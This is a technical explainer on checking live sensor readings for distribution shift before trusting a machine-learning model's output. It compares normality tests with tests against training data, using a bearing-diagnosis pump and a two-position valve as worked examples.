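# Detecting distribution shift between training and deployment sensor data with normality tests

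## What the check is for and the ideas it rests on

A machine-learning model trained on stored sensor readings is reliable only while live readings resemble them. Often the live readings change because machines change speed, technicians replace parts or sensors age. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, which is the probability distribution the training readings came from, and the distribution of the live readings. One way to catch it is to run a statistical test on each window, a short block of consecutive live readings, and to use the model's output only if the test passes. The test may check whether the readings follow a normal (Gaussian, bell-shaped) distribution or whether they agree with the training data.

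As an example, take a pump whose shaft turns in a rolling bearing. An accelerometer on the bearing housing measures vibration 42,000 times a second. A neural network reads one second of this signal at a time and gives a probability for each of several kinds of damage that lead to bearing failure. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) describes networks of roughly this kind, trained on vibration recordings from bearings. Those networks ran without any check on the incoming data, so the check on the pump is added here for illustration.

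After one second, the system has a window of 42,000 readings, which it sends to both the network and a test. The network computes its output, say a 2% probability of a damaged inner ring. The test compares the window with a reference sample, a set of readings stored from training, and returns a number between 0 and 1 called a p-value. A small p-value means that such a window would be surprising if nothing had changed. The designer has set the threshold at 0.01. With a p-value of 0.40, the window passes, the 2% goes to the maintenance schedule, and the pump keeps running. With a p-value of 0.004, the window fails, and the system can either flag the output, sending the 2% to a technician with a warning that the readings look unfamiliar, or withhold it and fall back on something that does not depend on the network, such as an inspection by hand. A test that must pass before anything downstream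 uses the output is called a precondition check. This check examines only the readings, so the 2% could be right or wrong whether the window passes or fails.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Before deployment, developers measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, which they collected along with the training data but did not use for training. This measures the model's average error only over the distribution that produced the held-out data. If the distribution changes, the average error can be very different, and the earlier measurement will not show this.

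Vieira and colleagues showed how large the difference can be by keeping a trained network fixed and changing only the test data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types. This area is the probability that the network ranks a random faulty window above a random fault-free one, so guessing scores 50%. On recordings from Paderborn University, a network that took the raw signal as input scored 98.6% on repeat measurements of the bearings in its training set, 86.9% on the same bearings under an operating condition missing from training, and 54.3% on bearings absent from training. On another widely used dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, the score fell from 100% to 63.2%.

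Their explanation is that each bearing has its own vibration signature, and a network can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the damage. They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 48 artificial bearings, where the best possible accuracy from the true signs of damage was 90.3%. A simple classifier scored above that ceiling when the test samples came from bearings in its training set, which it could do only by recognising them. Published evaluations seldom rule out this effect. Of 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not describe its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%. Some more recent papers are clearer about the limits of their test data. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), for example, describes its Case Western results as a test of new operating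 conditions and not of new bearings.

For the pump, the 99% figure on the data sheet may hold only until a technician fits a new bearing. A test on the readings might not detect the change, because the new bearing's signature can mislead the network without changing the overall distribution of the readings much.

### Kinds of shift

If x is a window of readings and y is the correct output, here the true state of the bearing, then their joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). P(x) describes how often each kind of window occurs, and P(y | x) is the distribution of the correct output given the window.

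Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a plant slows a pump from 2,000 to 1,500 revolutions per minute, the vibration moves to other frequencies, but a cracked ring is still the same fault. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a speed change on a gearbox in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*. They trained a network on steady running at two speeds, then tested it while the speed moved from one to the other and back. With a broken gear tooth, its average accuracy was 0.80. When they instead varied the load between 20 and 15 newton metres at constant speed, which is also a covariate shift, the network made no errors.

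Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and correct output. Suppose the plant tightens its rules so that slight pitting of the ring, once considered healthy, now counts as a fault. The pump vibrates as before, but the network's answers for slightly pitted rings are now wrong. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call this concept drift and define it strictly, with the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a test on the readings cannot detect it. They also list label shift, in which the correct outputs change in frequency but the inputs that go with each output look the same as before. This happens, for example, when a fleet of pumps ages and more of the bearings are faulty.

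Sensor drift is a gradual change in what a sensor reports for the same physical quantity. As the accelerometer on the pump loses sensitivity over the years, it reports smaller and smaller numbers for the same motion. *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) describes a real case at Cape Point, where the distribution of a cheap carbon dioxide sensor's readings changed shape from one part of the record to the next far more than that of the reference instrument beside it.

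Sensor drift can look like covariate shift in the data but also be partly concept shift for the network. If the accelerometer loses half its sensitivity, a damaged bearing may produce readings only as strong as those of a healthy bearing in the training data. The physics of the bearing has not changed, but the correct output for a given set of recorded readings has.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied the same ambiguity in customer records, where a drop in recorded activity can mean that customers are losing interest or that a database join has failed. They estimated a model's current F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false positives, with a method that assumes the customers have changed. When that assumption was true, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change.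 When the join had failed, misreading the shift as a change in customers gave an error of 0.16, while assuming no change gave 0.09. The engineer at the pump faces the same difficulty with vibration data, because weaker readings may come from a pump that is vibrating less or from a failing sensor, and the readings alone may not be enough to tell which.

### The vocabulary of a statistical test

Every test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that is rejected only if the data are strong evidence against it. When a test compares a window with training data, the null hypothesis is that the window and the reference sample came from the same distribution, which can be of any kind. A normality test's null hypothesis is that the window came from a normal distribution with any mean and variance. The test reduces the window to a single number, the test statistic, which grows as the data depart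 from the null hypothesis.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which the test does not provide. The designer chooses a threshold beforehand, called the significance level and written α, and the test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it.

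The test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed, and α is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts for a single test. With α at 0.01, about one unchanged window in a hundred fails the test. A missed shift is a pass when something has changed. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a given shift is present. If a certain loss of speed triggers the alarm in 70 windows out of 100, the power against it is 0.7 and the probability of missing it in any one window is 0.3. Power depends on the shift, so the same test may detect a large change of speed nearly every time and a 2% loss of sensitivity in the accelerometer hardly ever.

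The designer sets α directly but can't set power directly, because power depends on the shift, the length of the window and the choice of test. This matters more for a precondition check than for most uses of statistics, since α limits how often the check withholds a good output but not how often it lets a bad one through. A p-value of 0.40 means only that the test found little evidence of change. Dolin and colleagues, like many engineers, call this outcome "accept", but a test on too few readings will "accept" almost any data.

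### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An engineer who sees "test passed" may take it to mean that the window of sensor data is normally distributed, that it matches the training distribution, or that the model is still accurate on it.

Normality is relevant because many healthy machines produce readings that are close to normal. *On the Peak-to-Average Power Ratio of Vibration Signals* (2023) justifies this assumption by the central limit theorem and shows roughly bell-shaped histograms from aircraft, a drone and a wind-turbine gearbox, but acknowledges that the assumption may not hold everywhere. The theorem applies to the sum of many small independent contributions, such as minor impacts and frictions in a machine, so having many readings does not by itself make them normal. *Applications of robust statistics for cyclostationarity detection in non-Gaussian signals* (2025) describes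 the usual simplified model of local damage, in which the healthy bearing produces a normal background and the rolling parts add a sharp impulse at regular intervals as they strike the damaged spot.

The pump's network is meant to recognise damaged bearings, so its training data include them, and many of those windows are not normally distributed. A normality test used as a precondition check would therefore tend to withhold the network's output just when a bearing begins to fail. Comparing new data with a reference sample that includes data from damaged bearings avoids this problem, at least for the kinds of damage in the sample.

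Data from healthy machines can also be far from normally distributed. Grzesiek, Witulska and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic framework for the identification and statistical quantification of impulsivity*, analysed a four-piston gas compressor whose vibration is full of impulses even when it runs properly. Non-normal windows are expected from that machine, and a perfectly normal one would be a reason to check the pistons. *Approach to the Quantitative Diagnosis of Rolling Bearings* supports the same point with measurements of kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. After splitting a turbine bearing's signal into components, the study found a kurtosis of about 5.8 to 6.7 for the most affected component under each fault, and at most 1.94 in the healthy state. It calls the healthy signal normal, although 1.94 is some way below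 3.

A window can also be normal and still not match the training data. Halving normally distributed readings produces another normal distribution with half the spread, so an accelerometer that has lost half its sensitivity could pass a normality test indefinitely. When the training readings are normal, a clearly non-normal window cannot match them, but a normal window might not match them either.

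A shift in the sensor data does not always reduce accuracy, and accuracy can fall without one. The change of load in the gearbox experiment altered the signal but did not make the network less accurate, while the new replacement rule at the pump makes the network wrong without changing the readings. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, call harmless shifts benign and point out that tests for any change in the inputs will raise alarms on them. Leest and colleagues, drawing on studies of how engineers monitor deployed models, describe the correlation between input drift and loss of performance as weak.

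For this reason Dolin and colleagues test the two separately. One null hypothesis is that the distribution is the same before and after deployment. The other is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the user chooses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the second kind of test. Their null hypothesis is that the model's average expected loss since deployment never exceeds its loss under nominal conditions by more than a set tolerance, and their method bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The method needs some correct answers from the live period, and for the pump, getting one means stopping the machine and opening the housing. They argue that methods that don't use correct answers rest on assumptions about the model that are hard to verify.

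Nguyen and colleagues tried to judge more directly whether a model's accuracy has dropped, without needing correct answers for the live data. They briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its predictions on a batch of live data while still giving correct answers on labelled examples from training conditions. If the model can easily do both, its training probably didn't cover data like that batch. On 14 datasets, the method resisted false alarms from benign shifts better than existing methods did. But its proof covers only extreme shifts, and the condition the proof relies on failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it under more moderate shifts.

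A normality test on live readings is attractive because it needs far fewer resources than any of this. Evidence from theory, simulation, recorded data and safety assurance mainly concerns how far the test's result for the first question can also be used to answer the other two.

### Testing a window and scoring a single input

Other monitors examine inputs one at a time. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019), a survey of automated driving, distinguishes monitors that detect an input far from the training data from those that detect a change in the distribution of the inputs as a whole. The simplest score for a single input is its distance from the training average, measured in standard deviations. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes this score for values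 inside a neural network. A monitor might reject anything more than three standard deviations away, since about 99.7% of a normal distribution lies closer than that.

Applied to single readings from the pump, such a score both raises false alarms and misses real faults. A healthy, normally distributed window of 42,000 readings contains more than a hundred beyond three standard deviations, so the monitor would raise alarms every second. If the accelerometer then lost half its sensitivity, the readings would move closer to zero and the alarms would almost stop. No single reading would look odd, but the 42,000 together would have half their former spread, which a comparison with the reference sample would detect immediately. Scoring single readings works better for a brief burst of electrical interference, because the peak stands out as a single value, while a test that compares the bulk of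 two distributions may barely respond to a few readings in 42,000.

The distinction is easy to miss at the pump because the network's input is a window. A single-input monitor would reduce the one-second window to one point, perhaps a short list of features, and measure its distance from the corresponding points in training. A test on the window treats the same second as a sample of 42,000 values and examines their distribution, usually ignoring their order. Two windows with the same histogram can contain quite different vibration sequences, so an input that is new to the network can pass a test on its distribution.

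The network's confidence also cannot replace a measure of how unusual an input is. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and his co-authors trained networks to classify handwritten digits and then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these pictures, the network assigned a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

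## How the tests work and which changes each can detect

Normality tests and comparisons with the training data both use the n readings in a window, x₁, …, xₙ, usually sorted from smallest to largest. The formulas below write the sorted readings as x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎. A test raises an alarm when its statistic crosses the critical value. Every critical value in this section assumes independent readings, though readings from fast sensors are often not independent, and most are for a significance level of 5%.

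### Five normality tests

Most normality tests first standardise each reading xᵢ using the window's own mean x̄ and standard deviation s, which gives zᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/s. If the readings come from a normal distribution, the standardised values roughly follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Its cumulative distribution function, Φ, gives the probability of a value at or below a given point.

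*Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) describes the Shapiro–Wilk test as a check on how straight a normal Q–Q plot is. To draw this plot, an engineer sorts the readings and plots each one against the average value at the same rank in a standard normal sample of the same size. Normal readings fall close to a straight line, and the slope of the line is their standard deviation. The test estimates the standard deviation from this slope and compares its square with the ordinary variance:

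W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The weights are a = mᵀV⁻¹ / (mᵀV⁻¹V⁻¹m)^½, where m and V are the means and covariance matrix of a sorted standard normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the other statistics in this section, it falls as the data depart from normality, so the alarm goes off when W is below a critical value. No simple formula gives this value, so statisticians find it by simulation. For 50 readings it is about 0.947. *Normality Testing with Neural Networks* (Simić, 2020) gives 5,000 readings as the upper limit of the standard algorithm. The pump's window has 42,000, so its designer would have to test a subset or use another test.

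The Lilliefors and Anderson–Darling tests compare two curves. One is the empirical distribution function Fₙ(x), the fraction of readings in the window at or below x. The other is the normal curve with the window's own mean and standard deviation. The Lilliefors statistic D is the largest vertical gap between them. Since Fₙ jumps upwards at every reading, the computer has to check the gap on both sides of each jump:

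D = max over i of { i/n − Φ(z₍ᵢ₎), Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) − (i − 1)/n }

At 5% the critical value is about 0.886/√n, or 0.125 for 50 readings.

The Anderson–Darling test adds up the squared gaps along the whole curve. Before adding, it divides each squared gap by Φ(1 − Φ), which is small in the tails, so a small gap there counts for much more than the same gap in the middle. (Leaving out this division gives the Cramér–von Mises test.) For sorted data the integral reduces to a sum:

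A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍ₙ₊₁₋ᵢ₎))]

The engineer multiplies A² by 1 + 0.75/n + 2.25/n² to correct for short windows, then compares the result with 0.752. Some tables list 0.787, which belongs with an older correction factor, so the factor and the critical value should come from the same table.

The Jarque–Bera test uses only two features of the histogram. Skewness S measures how lopsided it is and is 0 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis K is 3 for a normal distribution. If mₖ is the average of (xᵢ − x̄)ᵏ, then S = m₃/m₂^(3/2), K = m₄/m₂² and

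JB = n [S²/6 + (K − 3)²/24]

In large normal samples, S has variance 6/n and K has variance 24/n, so JB is the sum of two squared, roughly standard normal variables. It therefore approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The critical value at significance level α is −2 ln α, which is 5.99 at 5% and 9.21 at 1%.

The approximation is poor in short windows, because kurtosis approaches its limiting distribution slowly. Kamath, Poojari and Varsha (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of normality tests under varying skewness and kurtosis*, applied 13 tests to 10,000 simulated normal samples of each size. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Jarque–Bera raised false alarms on 2.1% of samples of 20 and 4.4% of samples of 200. At 1%, however, the correct critical value for 100 readings is about 12.4, so a designer who uses the approximate value, 9.21, gets more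 false alarms than intended. Simić describes a partial remedy by the economist Carlos Urzúa, which replaces the limiting means and variances of S and K with their exact values for each n.

D'Agostino's K-squared test, also called the D'Agostino–Pearson test, uses the same two features but first transforms each one so that it is close to standard normal even in short windows. For skewness, it divides S by its exact standard deviation, √(6(n − 2)/((n + 1)(n + 3))), to get Y, and then computes

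Z₁ = δ ln(Y/a + √((Y/a)² + 1))

where δ and a depend only on n. For kurtosis, it subtracts the exact mean, 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), divides by the exact standard deviation and applies a cube-root transformation to get Z₂. The statistic is K² = Z₁² + Z₂², again with a critical value of 5.99. Simulated 5% critical values are slightly higher, at 6.27 for 100 readings and 6.04 for 1,000. The method needs at least 20 readings. Because the Jarque–Bera and K-squared tests look only at skewness and kurtosis, a distribution with a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3 can get past both of them at any window length, even if its shape is plainly not normal.

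### Why estimating the mean and variance changes the critical value

Lilliefors's D has the same form as the older Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between Fₙ and a distribution the engineer fixed beforehand. When the fixed distribution is correct and n is large, the probability that √n D exceeds t is close to 2e^(−2t²). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(½ ln 40) = 1.358, so the 5% critical value is 1.358/√n. The Lilliefors critical value is about a third lower, at 0.886/√n.

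The Lilliefors test fits the normal curve to the window itself, so the curve moves up when the readings run high and widens when they are spread out. This makes the gap between the curve and the readings' empirical distribution smaller than it would be for a curve fixed in advance. For a window of n readings, the variance of the gap at the centre of the distribution is 0.25/n with a fixed normal curve. Estimating the mean removes 1/(2πn), or about 0.159/n, leaving about 0.091/n. The effect is larger for the Anderson–Darling test, whose critical value falls from 2.492 to 0.752.

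Lilliefors found his critical values by simulation, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) does the same with 1,000 standard normal samples of 15,494 values each. The simulated 5% critical value for D was 0.0074, compared with 0.0071 from the Lilliefors formula and 0.0109 from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula.

A designer who fits the curve to the window but uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov critical value gets a much weaker test than intended. With 50 readings, the test raises an alarm only when D reaches 0.192 instead of 0.125. The approximate formula for Lilliefors p-values in the Python library statsmodels gives 0.049 for D = 0.125 and less than 0.001 for D = 0.192. A designer who wanted one false alarm in 20 windows would therefore get fewer than one in a thousand, with a corresponding loss of power to detect real departures from normality.

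The mistake is easy to make because both tests compute the same D from the same fitted curve. The R Documentation page for *lillie.test {nortest}*, a widely used implementation of the Lilliefors test, warns against taking the p-value from the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov function. *Testing for normality in regression models* (Midway and White, 2025) counted how often biology journals mentioned each normality test. The plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accounted for 32% of mentions and the Lilliefors version for 3%. Some of the papers that mentioned the plain test may have used the right correction without naming it, but most probably did not.

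Dividing by the window's own standard deviation can also hide very heavy tails. *Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (Lawford, 2026) presents a test for one family of distributions with infinite variance. When the sample was standardised by its mean and standard deviation, the test had essentially no power against that family, because a few extreme values make the standard deviation so large that the rest of the sample shrinks towards zero. Standardising by the median and interquartile range gave good power.

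### Why normality tests miss changes of mean and variance

Fitting the curve to the window has a more serious consequence for a precondition check. Suppose u₁, …, uₙ is a sample from the standard normal distribution, and let xᵢ = μ + σuᵢ for any mean μ and any σ > 0. The x values are then a sample from the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², written N(μ, σ²). Their sample mean is x̄ = μ + σū and their sample standard deviation is σ times that of the u values, so

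(xᵢ − x̄)/sₓ = (μ + σuᵢ − μ − σū)/(σsᵤ) = (uᵢ − ū)/sᵤ

Both μ and σ cancel in the standardised values. The Lilliefors, Anderson–Darling, Jarque–Bera and K-squared statistics depend on the readings only through these values, so they are the same for x as for u. In the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, the weights aᵢ add up to zero because the normal distribution is symmetric, so μ drops out of the numerator. The statistic is then σ²(Σ aᵢu₍ᵢ₎)² divided by σ²Σ(uᵢ − ū)², and σ² cancels too.

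Each statistic therefore has the same distribution whenever the readings are normal, whatever their mean and variance, so the probability of an alarm is always α. If the live readings shift from one normal distribution to another, the test raises alarms no more often than before, even with a longer window.

Simulations agree with the proof. Kamath and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a standard normal distribution, from one with its mean moved to 3 and from one with a smaller spread. The Shapiro–Wilk test rejected 5.0%, 4.8% and 5.0% of the samples, respectively. In *A test for normality based on self-similarity*, Anarat and Schwender (2026) used six normal distributions with means from −2 to 3 and standard deviations from 3 down to 0.5. Across sample sizes from 10 to 500, the rejection rates of the Shapiro–Wilk and Anderson–Darling tests differed from 5% by no more than chance would explain.

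The cancellation does not require the u values to be normal. If the pump's accelerometer loses half its sensitivity or acquires a constant offset, the five statistics stay exactly the same. A normality test therefore cannot detect either change, although both are among the most common forms of sensor drift.

When the training distribution is itself normal, with known mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the designer can add two tests to detect the changes in mean and spread that a normality test misses. The test for the mean compares √n(x̄ − μ₀)/σ₀ with ±1.96. The test for the spread compares (n − 1)s²/σ₀² with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The normality test still covers the shape, but running all three tests on each window means dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate among them.

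### Power against changes of shape

Normality tests can detect a change of shape, and the best test depends on the new shape. *Min-max approach for comparison of univariate normality tests* compares 14 tests on samples of 25, 50 and 75, starting from the fact that no test is the most powerful against every alternative. Anarat and Schwender provide the widest recent comparison of the five tests above, and add a new test of their own. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination of distribution, parameter value and sample size (from 10 to 500), with α at 5%.

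One paper compared a new normality test with established ones on skewed data from gamma, chi-squared, lognormal and Weibull distributions. Of the established tests, only Shapiro–Wilk performed about as well as the new one. This matters for readings that can't go below zero, such as flow rates or signal energy, where a fault often stretches the upper tail.

Tests that use kurtosis are better at detecting heavy tails. Two of them, Jarque–Bera and D'Agostino–Pearson, did best on Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. All the tests are weak when the tails are only slightly heavy and the window is short. *Omnibus test for normality based on the Edgeworth expansion* reports results for stable distributions, a family whose index is 2 for the normal and falls as the tails get heavier. With 50 readings and an index of 1.96, Jarque–Bera rejected normality in 16.1% of samples,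 D'Agostino–Pearson in 16.0%, Shapiro–Wilk in 15.5% and Anderson–Darling in 10.5%. Even the best of these tests would therefore miss about five windows in six, although a stable distribution with an index below 2 has infinite variance and so is very different from the normal in theory.

The Jarque–Bera (JB) test is poor at detecting short tails. Kurtosis can't be less than 1, so short tails alone can't raise JB above n/6 in a symmetric window of n readings. With 35 readings, that is too low to reach the critical value of 5.99. With 100 readings, the kurtosis has to fall below 1.8, which is the kurtosis of a uniform distribution. D'Agostino–Pearson avoids this problem by transforming the kurtosis first. In Anarat and Schwender's simulations, it had the highest power of any test on mixtures of uniform and normal noise from 50 readings upwards. On purely uniform data, D'Agostino–Pearson and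 Shapiro–Wilk both reached a power of 70% with 50 readings.

*When Normality Tests Detect Equilibrium Distributions of Finite N-Body Systems* (2025) shows how slowly some tests gain power. Its data come from the equilibrium distribution of a five-body physical system. The table gives the percentage of samples on which each test detected the departure from normality.

| Readings | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | Cramér–von Mises | Jarque–Bera | Shapiro–Wilk |
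|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 44 |
| 500 | 40 | 49 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 91 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Against a short-tailed distribution, the Jarque–Bera test goes from almost no power with 100 readings to complete power with 500, as expected. With 100 readings, the tests that compare curves detect the departure from normality barely more often than they raise false alarms. *On two simple tests for normality with high power* (2010) notes that Jarque–Bera had done poorly in earlier comparisons but was popular in econometrics. That choice makes some sense, because financial data tend to have heavy tails, which the test detects best.

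A machine that switches between two settings produces readings whose histogram has two peaks. The tests that compare curves work well on such data. According to *Cauchy combination omnibus test for normality*, an earlier simulation study by Thadewald and Büning found that Anderson–Darling performed best on it. In Anarat and Schwender's study, Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Lilliefors performed best when the peaks were far apart.

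Simić cites eleven simulation studies in which the standard tests had low power for windows of fewer than 100 readings. In very long windows, the tests can reject normality over very small departures. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* tests 15,494 recorded heights whose histogram looks normal, with a skewness of 0.11 and a kurtosis of 3.67. Every test rejects normality, and the JB statistic is 320. The pump's window is almost three times as long, so with α at 0.01, JB reaches its critical value when the kurtosis is only 3.07, which is unlikely to matter to the neural network. Lawford points out that a rejection does not show how the data differ from normal.

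### Comparing a window with a fixed training distribution

A test needs a reference from training to detect a change of mean or spread. Let F₀ be the cumulative distribution function of the training distribution, fixed before deployment. The one-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the largest gap between Fₙ and F₀ and compares it with 1.358/√n at the 5% significance level, or 1.628/√n at the 1% level. F₀ can have any continuous shape, so the test also works for machines whose healthy signal is not normal, such as the piston compressor described earlier.

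The same critical value is valid for every F₀ because of the probability integral transform. It replaces each reading with uᵢ = F₀(xᵢ), the fraction of the training distribution at or below that reading. If nothing has changed, the transformed values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To see this for a continuous, increasing F₀, take any v between 0 and 1. Then

P(F₀(X) ≤ v) = P(X ≤ F₀⁻¹(v)) = F₀(F₀⁻¹(v)) = v

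which is the definition of a uniform distribution. Any comparison with a known distribution thus becomes a test for uniformity, with one table of critical values for all machines. The histogram of the transformed values also shows what kind of change has happened. Readings that have moved up crowd towards 1, readings with less spread crowd around 0.5, and readings with more spread pile up at both ends.

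The one-sample Anderson–Darling test replaces Φ(zᵢ) with uᵢ in the formula for A² and needs no correction factor. Its critical values are 2.492 at the 5% level and 3.857 at the 1% level. *Integrated empirical measures and generalizations of classical goodness-of-fit statistics* (2024) compares samples of 100 with a fixed standard normal distribution when the true distribution is normal with a different mean or variance, a change that normality tests miss. In 100,000 simulated samples, generalised versions of Anderson–Darling were slightly more powerful than generalised versions of Cramér–von Mises.

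Applying Φ⁻¹ to the transformed values makes them standard normal when nothing has changed. The result then has to be tested against the standard normal distribution, with the mean fixed at 0 and the variance at 1. An ordinary normality test allows any mean and variance, so it can miss a change in either. For example, if the training distribution is normal, Φ⁻¹(F₀(x)) equals (x − μ₀)/σ₀, so a change only in the mean of x shifts the mean of the result but leaves it normal.

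*A novel scale-space approach for multinormality testing and the k-sample problem* notes that these critical values hold only when the null distribution is fully known. In practice, the designer estimates F₀ from finite training data, so it contains errors. Their effect is negligible with a hundred times as many training readings as window readings. But if the designer takes F₀ directly from a training sample no larger than the window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a nominal 5% level raises false alarms on about 31% of unchanged windows.

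### Comparing a window with a reference sample

Two-sample tests take this error into account. Let Gₘ be the empirical distribution function of a reference sample of m training readings, and let N = n + m be the combined sample size. The critical values below are approximations for large samples of continuous readings.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between Fₙ and Gₘ. Its critical value at 5% is 1.358 √(1/n + 1/m), which approaches the one-sample value as the reference sample grows.

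The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps at all N readings:

T = (nm/N²) Σ (Fₙ(z) − Gₘ(z))²

and raises an alarm above 0.461. The two-sample Anderson–Darling test divides each squared gap by H(z)(1 − H(z)) before adding, where H(z) is the fraction of the N readings at or below z, and leaves out the largest reading to avoid dividing by zero. Its critical value is again 2.492. Some software rescales the statistic first and so uses a different number.

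The Mann–Whitney test compares every live reading with every reference reading, and its statistic U is the number of pairs in which the live reading is larger. If nothing has changed, U has mean nm/2 and variance nm(N + 1)/12. The test raises an alarm when U is more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean.

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a library that monitors data for machine-learning models, recommends a test for each kind of change. It includes no experiments to support these recommendations, but most of them follow from the tests' formulas.

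It recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for shifts in the bulk of the distribution. In the tails, both cumulative distribution curves are close to 0 or 1, so the gap between them is small however extreme the readings are. If electrical interference turns 1% of readings into large spikes, the gap between the old and new distributions is at most 0.01, and the critical value doesn't fall to 0.01 until the window has about 18,400 readings.

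The Anderson–Darling test is well suited to detecting changes in the tails. It multiplies the squared gap by about 101 at the point that only 1% of readings exceed, compared with 4 at the median. DataEval warns that the test may also react to noise in the tails that doesn't affect the model.

The documentation recommends the Cramér–von Mises test over Kolmogorov–Smirnov for gradual sensor ageing and other small changes across the whole range. Cramér–von Mises adds up the gaps between the cumulative distributions, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov uses only the largest gap.

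Mann–Whitney is best for detecting a change in the median, particularly when the data contain outliers, because it uses only the order of the readings and not their size. Even so, Midway and White put its efficiency on normal data at 95% of that of the t-test, the standard test for a difference in means. But it is nearly useless for detecting a change in spread. If the pump's accelerometer loses half its sensitivity and the readings are normal with mean zero, a live reading is still larger than a reference reading half the time. With a large reference sample, Mann–Whitney then raises an alarm on about 0.2% of windows instead of 5%, because the narrower readings make its statistic, U, vary less. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the gap between the old and new distributions is 0.161, which equals the critical value at 71 readings, so the test would almost always raise an alarm on a window of a few hundred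 independent readings.

All of these tests handle one channel at a time. A machine with several sensors can change in a way that no single channel reveals, for example if noise that used to be independent in two channels becomes correlated. Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the channels at once. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is close to 1 for similar readings and close to 0 for dissimilar ones, where each reading is now a list with one value per channel. The squared discrepancy is

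MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent live readings, y and y′ are independent reference readings, and E denotes the average. If live readings resemble each other more than they resemble the reference readings, the result is positive. With the usual bell-shaped kernel it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. There is no general table of critical values. Instead, the computer pools the two samples, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a discrepancy as large as the real one. The cost grows with the square of the sample size, and the result depends on the width of the kernel, which the designer has to choose.

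### Two worked cases

In the first case, a thermometer on the pump gives normally distributed readings in training, with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. During deployment the mean rises to 23 degrees and the standard deviation stays the same. Each window has 50 independent readings.

The live readings are still normal, so each of the five normality tests raises an alarm on about 5% of windows, the same as before the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against the training distribution gives a very different result. The two distributions are six standard deviations apart, and the gap between their curves is widest halfway, at 21.5 degrees, where it is

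Φ(3) − Φ(−3) = 0.997

The critical value for 50 readings is 1.358/√50 = 0.192. The D from an actual window will usually be even closer to 1, because the lowest of 50 live readings is typically near 21.9 degrees, which is above 99.99% of the training distribution. The test could also detect a much smaller change, since the gap between the distributions reaches 0.192 when the mean has risen by only about 0.24 degrees.

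In the second case, a valve spends half its time in each of two positions. Its sensor readings, in training and in deployment, come from an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), so nothing has changed. The mixture has a mean of 0 and a skewness of 0. Its variance is 1 + 2² = 5, and the average fourth power of a reading is 2⁴ + 6 × 2² + 3 = 43, so its kurtosis is 43/5² = 1.72. With windows of 200 readings,

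JB = 200 × (1.72 − 3)²/24 = 13.7

which is far above 5.99. The kurtosis varies by only about 0.08 from one window of this length to the next, so practically every window fails. A comparison with the training distribution raises a false alarm on only 5% of windows. The result of the normality test also depends on the length of the window. With fewer than 88 readings, a window with exactly this kurtosis and no skewness would pass.

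Suppose the valve jams in its upper position. The live readings then all come from N(2, 1), which is normal, so the normality test's alarm rate drops to 5% even though the valve has failed. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against the training distribution would detect the change, because the distance between the two distributions is 0.477, about five times the critical value of 0.096 for 200 readings.

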